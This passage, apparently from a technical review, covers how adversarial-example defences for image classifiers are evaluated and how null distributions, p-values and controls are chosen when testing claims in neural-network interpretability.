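The partly successful attack left a defence for MNIST with 55% accuracy. The two defences that didn't hide gradients both used adversarial training, and the new attacks did not overturn their claims. The better known of the two still had 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

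The second row of the table shows that a weak attack can also damage a defence during training. Adding the encoding to adversarial training seemed to raise accuracy to 80%, but the combination was worse than adversarial training alone, because the network had learned to resist an attack that often failed to find its errors.

### Adaptive attacks that did not adapt enough

After these failures, researchers increasingly tested defences with adaptive attacks, which someone designs for the particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, estimate that the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. They then re-examined thirteen recent defences, twelve of them for images, and substantially weakened the claims of all thirteen. In most cases the original researchers had tried an adaptive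 attack. These are six of the results on CIFAR-10:

| Defence | Reported | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | 48% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training (one of two versions) | 55% | 37% |

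The ensemble diversity defense trains several networks to disagree in their wrong answers. Tramèr and colleagues lowered its accuracy under attack from 48% to 10% by running the usual kind of attack for longer with a better step size, so the original result was mostly due to an attack that stopped too early.

Mixup inference blends each image with others before classifying it. Under the stronger attack, the network was 43.9% accurate with this defence and 42.5% accurate without it. The stronger attack reduced the apparent benefit of the defence from 14.5 percentage points to 1.4.

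Some defences kept part of their effect. ME-Net deletes many pixels at random and reconstructs the image, and Tramèr and colleagues found that training on such images made the underlying network moderately robust even without adversarial training. Their results show that the original tests were inadequate but, as they stress, not that the ideas behind the defences are worthless. The remaining accuracies are only upper limits, because a better attack could lower them.

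### When random search beats a gradient attack

The √d gap can be used to check whether a gradient attack is working. In 3,072 dimensions, the most effective of 100,000 random perturbations of length ε typically moves a linear score only about 8% as far as the most effective possible perturbation of that length. A working gradient attack should therefore succeed wherever random search does. Athalye and colleagues recommend sampling at least 100,000 random points within distance ε of the input. If any of them fools the classifier when the gradient attack could not, the attack is probably faulty.

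They list several similar warning signs: attacks that take many steps don't beat those that take one, attacks with full access to the network don't beat those without it, a larger ball doesn't make success more likely, or some attacks fail even with no limit on the perturbation.

The defence that used error-correcting codes failed this last kind of check in its own published results. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.5. But changing each value by up to 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, which limits a classifier to 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The original researchers had interpreted the fall in accuracy at large limits as evidence that the defence was not hiding gradients.

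Random search can also succeed because the classifier's output is random. Tramèr and colleagues tried random search on a defence that classifies images by modelling how each class generates them. After a few thousand random tries per image, accuracy on MNIST fell below 50%, although standard gradient attacks had done poorly. But the classifier was random and misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5% per try, submitting the same unaltered image 60 times would produce at least one error 95% of the time. Measuring what the random perturbations added would therefore require submitting the unaltered image equally often. The original gradient attacks were also weak, since a better one later cut accuracy to below 5%.

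Measuring a defence's accuracy in random noise is another check that takes little compute. Ford and colleagues measured this accuracy for a range of published ImageNet defences already known to hide gradients, and none of them improved it. On its own, though, the check can wrongly cast doubt on a defence that works. The adversarially trained MNIST network, for example, had become more robust to small perturbations without becoming more accurate in noise.

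### Equal norm and the true label

A robustness claim assumes a threat model, which specifies what the attacker knows and may change. When researchers compare attacks within a norm ball, they usually also assume that every input in the ball still belongs to the original class. But equal norm doesn't guarantee that perturbations preserve the class or are equally visible.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, replace the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changes the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size is only about 0.05 per value, because the image has 150,528 values, and they describe it as imperceptible. A classifier should ignore the noise but respond to the pineapple, so no single Euclidean limit is right for both.

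Limits in different norms are also hard to compare. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 stays within the usual ℓ∞ limit and has a Euclidean length of 1.74. Changing a single value by the maximum of 1 far exceeds that limit, even though the perturbation's Euclidean length is only 1.

Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. In a sensitivity failure, the usual kind of adversarial example, the true class stays the same but the classifier's answer changes. In an invariance failure, the true class changes but the classifier's answer stays the same. To produce invariance failures on MNIST, they altered digits until they resembled other digits, either automatically or by hand, within the limits that researchers use to test robustness. Forty people then labelled the results. The figures below give the share of altered images to which at least 70% of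 people assigned the same new label:

| ℓ∞ limit | Automated changes | Changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One published defence was proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only 63% of the time. On the 50 examples made by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but under its definition of accuracy, "3" is still the right answer after the change has turned the image into a 5.

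Adversarially trained networks also did worse than an undefended one on the examples that had changed people's labels. At a limit of 0.3, the undefended network agreed with people on 33% of the automated examples, while a network trained to resist changes of that size agreed on none. This comparison favours the undefended network by design, because a network that met its robustness target perfectly would never change its answer within the limit and so would get all these images wrong. The result is therefore better evidence that the target was wrong than that the undefended network is safer overall.

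A better distance measure can't easily solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues consider a distance that always ranks changes within a class as smaller than changes between classes. They prove that finding one is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use it to classify any image correctly by finding the nearest labelled example. Researchers who steer language models can match perturbations on off-target KL divergence instead of length, but matching images on whether their true class has changed requires human judgement.

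### Standard practice in 2025 and 2026

The usual test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) explains that AutoAttack became popular because it combines different kinds of attack and automatically checks whether they have converged. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models with it and found that reported accuracies were often more than ten percentage points too high.

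AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the developers of a defence can't choose a convenient step size or stop the attack early. One of the four doesn't use gradients, which helps to expose defences that hide them. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it, which matters because different attacks may succeed on different images. If two attacks each lower accuracy from 100% to 60% but succeed on entirely different images, the true accuracy under attack is at most 20%.

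AutoAttack doesn't adapt to a new defence, however, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded from their thirteen cases that adaptive attacks can't be automated. A low score under AutoAttack is strong evidence against a defence, but a defence that scores well might still fail against an attack designed for it.

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that many tests of the attacks themselves still use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal computing budgets. Its benchmark, AttackBench, ranks existing implementations of gradient-based attacks under the same conditions, so that researchers can choose a strong one before testing a defence.

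Most headline results still concern one norm and one limit on perturbation size. *Auto-ART* cites a benchmark of 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths, in which accuracy was below random guessing in the worst case. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) proposes combining minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The sizes of these perturbations show how accuracy changes with the limit, ε, so the result depends less on a single chosen value.

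None of these tools tests whether the true class has changed. This is probably a minor problem for CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of 8/255, because the work Tramèr and colleagues cite on fooling human labellers used changes of 25/255. It is more serious when researchers try to train networks to resist larger changes, and some have already aimed for 32/255.

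## How to choose a null distribution and test against it

A claim can be false in several ways, and the right null distribution depends on which of them a researcher wants to rule out.

| Null | What it preserves | What it destroys | Claim it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic directions | length | any relation to the activations | the effect exceeds that of an arbitrary push |
| Covariance-matched directions | how activations vary and correlate | any particular concept | the effect exceeds that of a realistic push |
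| PCA-subspace directions | the main axes of variation | the position within those axes | the effect exceeds that of other high-variance directions |
| Sign-randomised vectors | the text pairs and the method | the consistent labelling | the consistent difference within the pairs matters |
| Unrelated contrast pairs | the method and realistic activations | the concept | this concept matters more than other contrasts |
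| Equal-sized component sets | the number of components | the choice of components | these components matter more than others |
| Scrambled ablations | the size and place of the change | its relation to what the component computed | the component's content matters |
| Untrained networks | the architecture and the inputs | everything the network learned | the finding depends on training |
| Maximum-entropy data | chosen means and covariances | all other structure | the pattern is not a by-product of simpler ones |

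Someone who claims that a vector represents formality needs a null that lacks formality but otherwise matches the vector as closely as possible, such as vectors from unrelated contrast pairs. Covariance-matched directions are enough for the weaker claim that the vector does more than a realistic random perturbation.

### Component sets of equal size

The obvious controls for a claim about a circuit are other circuits of the same size. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned this comparison into a formal test and applied it to six circuits, two from compiled Tracr models and four from trained models. The tasks for the latter four were indirect object identification (IOI), completing a range of years, documenting Python functions, and continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

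To draw a random circuit, they followed random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough edges. Edges picked one at a time would often not connect the input to the output, which would make the control very weak. They drew 100 circuits and tested the null hypothesis that fewer than 90% of random circuits are less faithful than the published one. To reject it at the 5% level, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

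The IOI and year-range circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The other two circuits from trained models were more faithful than random circuits containing 30% of the edges.

The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even a very large random circuit will usually lack an edge the task needs. If a task needs 50 particular edges and a random circuit keeps each edge with 90% probability, it will keep all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

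Shi and colleagues also removed each circuit and compared the damage with the damage from removing a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed this test when the random circuits came from the rest of the model. The Python circuit failed when the random circuits came from the whole model and so could share edges with the published one.

A circuit that outperforms random circuits may still contain parts it doesn't need. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the edges from the year-range circuit and about a fifth from the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

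### Ablations with scrambled content

Random component sets differ from the tested set in location as well as function, and some locations may be fragile. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) kept the location fixed and scrambled the change instead. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence.

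Replacing a block's output x with its mean x̄ adds this change to the residual stream:

Δ = x̄ − x

In the control, Kousar and Zia added the same numbers in a shuffled order. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed. They subtracted the damage caused by the shuffled change from the damage caused by the real one, and called the difference the content effect.

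They tested this on 50,000 images, averaging over ten shuffles per block. Two classifiers without Mamba blocks, Swin-T and DeiT-Small, served as comparisons:

| Model | Average accuracy lost per block (points) | Blocks with a significant content effect | Largest content effect, in either direction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.19 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 8 of 12 | 1.25 |
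| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 7 of 12 | 8.75 |

Removing one attention block from MambaVision-T lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which would have ranked it as the most important block in an ordinary ablation study. The shuffled change at the same place lowered accuracy by 1.29 points, so the block's high rank reflects a fragile location and a large change, not anything specific to what the block computes.

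MambaVision's content effects are small partly because its blocks do little damage. As a fraction of the damage in each model, content effects were 0.20 in MambaVision-T, similar to the 0.24 in Swin-T and much lower than the 0.91 in DeiT-Small.

Testing blocks one at a time also missed their combined effect. Removing all six attention blocks of MambaVision-T lowered performance by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 points for shuffled changes that stayed aligned across blocks. This fits the earlier evidence that components can compensate for each other's loss.

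### Untrained networks

A network with random weights can't contain a learned mechanism. If a method identifies one there, its results on the trained network need to be supported by other evidence.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this idea to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter most to a classifier. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input. In another, they trained a new network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. A map that explains what a network learned should change in both tests.

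Saliency maps from two common methods, plain gradients and GradCAM, changed when layers were randomized. Maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

The results for some methods depended on the measure. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation, but the positive and negative values in the map no longer correlated with those in the original map.

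The same check exposes a weakness in how researchers score sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs trained on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to SAEs trained on copies with random weights. A language model explained each feature, then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words were the ones that activated the feature.

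The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the random version of the smallest model did noticeably worse than the trained one. When the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding, scores fell almost to chance.

This pattern suggests that the scores depend largely on the model receiving the same vector for the same word each time. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to explain. A measure of how many different words activate a feature did distinguish trained models from random ones, because features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers only in the trained models.

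*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the check into a significance test by running the whole analysis on 100 randomised networks. In one experiment, probes were used to predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. When the task was to predict parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random networks.

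How much of the network to randomise depends on the question. A third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations and, for its null, randomised everything except the word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the end of the network, while the trained layers ended significantly higher. This null tests what the trained layers add to the embeddings. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether the model as a whole had learned anything about geography.

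Untrained networks are less useful as controls for steering and ablation, because an untrained language model has no behaviour to change. They are better for testing flexible methods, such as the alignment maps that fitted untrained networks perfectly. Milder versions of this control randomise a single block or use a checkpoint from partway through training.

Researchers can also keep the trained network and randomise part of the tool, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* does with SAEs. Its partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The scores were 0.69 and 0.72 on a test of how well individual features identify concepts, and 0.73 and 0.72 on a test of editing facts. Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has learned meaningful features, as is low reconstruction error. The results don't show that learned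 features are meaningless, because the rest of each SAE was still trained.

### Maximum-entropy nulls

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they look for patterns in the joint activity of many neurons. Some have reported that activity in the motor cortex follows rotating paths. Elsayed and Cunningham (2017), in *Structure in neural population recordings*, asked whether such patterns could be by-products of simpler facts: each neuron's activity changes smoothly over time, neurons correlate with one another, and similar tasks produce similar activity. With enough neurons, data with these properties might seem to rotate by chance.

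Their method generates artificial datasets that share these simple features with the real one but have as little other structure as possible. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* gives the mathematics. The recordings form a three-dimensional array of times, neurons and conditions. The method chooses the probability distribution P over artificial arrays S that maximises the entropy

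−∫ P(S) log P(S) dS

while requiring that, on average, the artificial arrays match the means of the real data and its covariances across times, neurons and conditions. Researchers can drop some of the requirements, for example by matching only the covariance across times. They then measure rotation in each artificial dataset and see whether the real data rotate more.

Covariance-matched directions are the simplest case of this idea, because researchers draw them from a normal distribution, which has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given mean and covariance. These directions don't reflect how activations change from token to token.

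Nobody appears to have used the full three-way version in a published test of a language model. It would suit claims about how activations change over a text, such as a claim that they trace a circle as the model counts. Tokens would replace times, activation dimensions would replace neurons, and prompts would replace conditions. Inserting the artificial activations into a model would be riskier. GPT-2 small responded differently around normally distributed activations than around real ones, so the insertion itself could cause the effect.

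### Calculating a p-value

Suppose a researcher measures the effect of a tested vector and of B draws from a null distribution, and k of the draws have an effect at least as large. The p-value is

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

The extra 1s count the tested vector as one more draw. If it is no different from the other draws, it is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 effects, so p will be 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, for any number of draws. Without the extra 1s, a vector compared with only one control would have a p-value of zero whenever its effect was larger.

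The number of draws from each null, B, limits how small p can be. Researchers who test against several nulls often use Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, then raises any corrected value that is lower than an earlier one to match it. If a vector beats every draw from three nulls, all three corrected values are 3/(B + 1).

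| Draws per null | Smallest p, one null | Smallest p, three nulls with Holm's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.030 |
| 299 | 0.0033 | 0.010 |
| 320 | 0.0031 | 0.0093 |

Luo and colleagues ran into this limit when they audited a steering vector. Their first screen used 100 draws from each of three nulls, so no vector could have passed at the 1% level. A p-value of 0.01 requires at least 299 draws. Their rule required a p-value strictly below 0.01, which takes at least 300, and they then used 320.

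The correction is stricter than necessary here. It is meant for cases where beating any one of the nulls counts as success, but Luo and colleagues required the vector to beat all three. If the vector is no better than one of the nulls, it has at most a 1% chance of passing that comparison at a threshold of 0.01, and so at most a 1% chance of passing all three. Without the correction, 100 draws would have been enough to get a p-value below 0.01. Their vector would still have failed, because its p-value in the comparison it failed was 5/321, or 0.0156, which is above 0.01.

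Using several draws also makes the estimated effect more reliable. In Kousar and Zia's experiment, the estimated content effect for the first block of Swin-T was 1.65 points with a single shuffle but 0.32 points when averaged over ten.

### When shuffled labels are a fair null

The argument about ranks assumes that the tested vector and the null draws would be exchangeable if the claim were false. With isotropic null draws, this would make the tested vector a uniformly random direction. Nobody thinks a vector computed from activations is one, so a small p-value rejects a hypothesis that nobody believed. The p-value is more useful as a description of how the vector ranks among random directions.

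For sign-randomised vectors the hypothesis is more meaningful, but there are at least three ways the test can go wrong.

- The pairs may differ consistently in something other than the concept, like the "Yes" and "No" that opened the answers in the sycophancy pairs.
- The pairs may not be independent. Suppose 100 pairs come from ten templates, and the ten pairs from a template all have the same difference, equally likely to be +1 or −1. The real total then has a standard deviation of about 32. Flipping every pair independently gives a null with a standard deviation of only 10, so a quite ordinary total can look more than three standard deviations from zero. The repair is to flip all the pairs from a template together.
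- The shuffle may ignore the pairing. If each pair covers one topic, subtracting one side from the other cancels the topic. Shuffling labels across all the texts brings topic differences back into the null vectors, which then vary for a reason that doesn't affect the tested one.

Small departures from exchangeability can add up over many pairs. The sensitivity analysis that overturned Luo and colleagues' positive results used a parameter of only 1.10, which by the usual convention allows odds of up to 1.1 to 1 between the two labellings of a pair. Over 1,000 pairs, those odds would produce on average 48 more pairs with one labelling than with the other, which is 1.5 standard deviations from an even split.

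### Matching the search

Suppose a researcher tests 100 candidate vectors that have no real effect, so their measured effects vary only because of noise. The best candidate will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A single random control would do that well only 0.6% of the time, so the best candidate looks highly significant. If the candidates are independent and each is tested at the 5% level, at least one would appear significant 99.4% of the time.

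A fair null has to include the search that produced the tested result. If that result was the best of 100 candidates, the researcher compares it with null draws that are each the best of 100 null candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes the search by rerunning the entire method on every randomised network. The same principle applies to searches over layers, strengths, token positions and prompts, and to directions found by gradient descent.

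Testing the best of 100 random directions on new data removes the advantage it gained from noise, but random directions also differ in their real effects. The best one may happen to align with a direction the model is sensitive to, in which case it will still beat a typical random direction on new data.

Matching the search takes more computing than an uncorrected test, but perhaps less than it seems. Reaching p = 0.05 takes at least 19 repetitions of a 100-candidate search, or 1,900 measurements. Comparing the winner with single random draws and multiplying its p-value by 100 takes at least 1,999 draws to reach the same threshold. Repeating the search also accounts for similarity between candidates, such as vectors from neighbouring layers. Multiplying by 100 ignores this similarity, which makes the test too strict.

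### Power and positive controls

Using too few null draws reduces a test's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Suppose a vector's true effect is larger than that of 98% of null draws. With 20 draws, the vector passes at the 5% level only if none of them has a larger effect, which happens 67% of the time. With 299 draws, it passes if no more than 14 have a larger effect, which happens more than 99% of the time.

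Too little data also reduces power. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* compared recordings with 1,000 maximum-entropy datasets. The researchers also wanted to test for rotation in muscle activity and limb movement, but had far fewer of those signals than neurons. When they randomly reduced the number of neurons to match, the rotation in the neurons was no longer significant, so a negative result for the muscles would have been weak evidence that they lacked rotation.

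A planted positive control helps researchers interpret such failures. They build in an effect of known size and check whether the test detects it, as Luo and colleagues did with their artificial directions.

Planted effects can also show that a task is possible. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests SAEs on synthetic activations made from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, one SAE design recovered 99.9% of them and another recovered only three features. Because the first design succeeded, the second's failure can't be explained by the features being impossible to recover.

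Kousar and Zia used existing models as positive controls. In part of their study, they froze the input-dependent parts of MambaVision's Mamba blocks, which had a modest effect. To check that the method could detect a larger effect, they applied it to a Mamba language model on a copying task that requires those parts. Copying accuracy fell from 19% to zero.

Failing to reject a null does not show that the claimed effect is absent. To argue that it is absent, a researcher can choose the smallest effect that would matter and show that the plausible range of effects lies below it. Kousar and Zia chose 0.10 percentage points. Averaged over the blocks of MambaVision-T, the content effect had a 90% interval of −0.044 to 0.016, so they could rule out an average effect of that size. But positive and negative effects in different blocks can cancel out in an average, and a block that does only 0.1 points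 of damage will easily meet such a limit.

The problem is most serious when a claim counts as supported because a test failed to reject it. In one of Shi and colleagues' stricter tests, the null hypothesis is that a circuit performs as well as the full model, and the circuit passes unless the data show otherwise. A small dataset would therefore make passing easier. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often such tests miss real differences.

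### The objection that no null is neutral

Choosing any null distribution requires judging which properties are part of the claim and which are incidental. Critics can therefore argue that the researcher's choice of null determines the result.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that whether a saliency method passes a test based on randomising the network's weights depends on the images used. In its modified tests, each image contains two objects and only one determines the correct label. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed these because it highlighted the relevant object in the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random network. Plain gradients also passed. In images with a single object, a map that follows edges will highlight that object whatever the network has learned, which may be why the original test was harder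 to pass.

A null can itself damage the model. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, Kousar and Zia's shuffled change lowered accuracy by 10.1 points, while the real ablation lowered it by only 1.4. Shuffling can put large values in places that normally hold small ones, so this control may be too harsh. Kousar and Zia therefore added a second null, which keeps every value in place and flips the signs of about half of them. This control is gentler but weaker, because about half of the change is identical to the real ablation. In MambaVision the two nulls gave nearly the same results, so the main finding there doesn't depend on the flaws of either one.

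Using several nulls is the best reply to the objection, because their different faults help limit the claim. If a formality vector has a larger effect than covariance-matched directions but not than vectors from unrelated contrast pairs, it outperforms a realistic random perturbation, but the experiment hasn't shown that formality is responsible. Someone who disputes one null can still use the results from the others. This works only if researchers choose the nulls before seeing the results and report all of them, since otherwise they can pick the null that most favors their claim.

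Even when a claim beats every null, other claims may do equally well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network in which two components, A and B, both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's output perfectly, and so does one containing only B. Both would beat random circuits, and no p-value can distinguish them, but more targeted interventions can. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1 but the circuit with only B outputs 0. If the input is 1 and the researcher sets A to 0, the network still outputs 1 but the circuit with only A outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the network in both cases.
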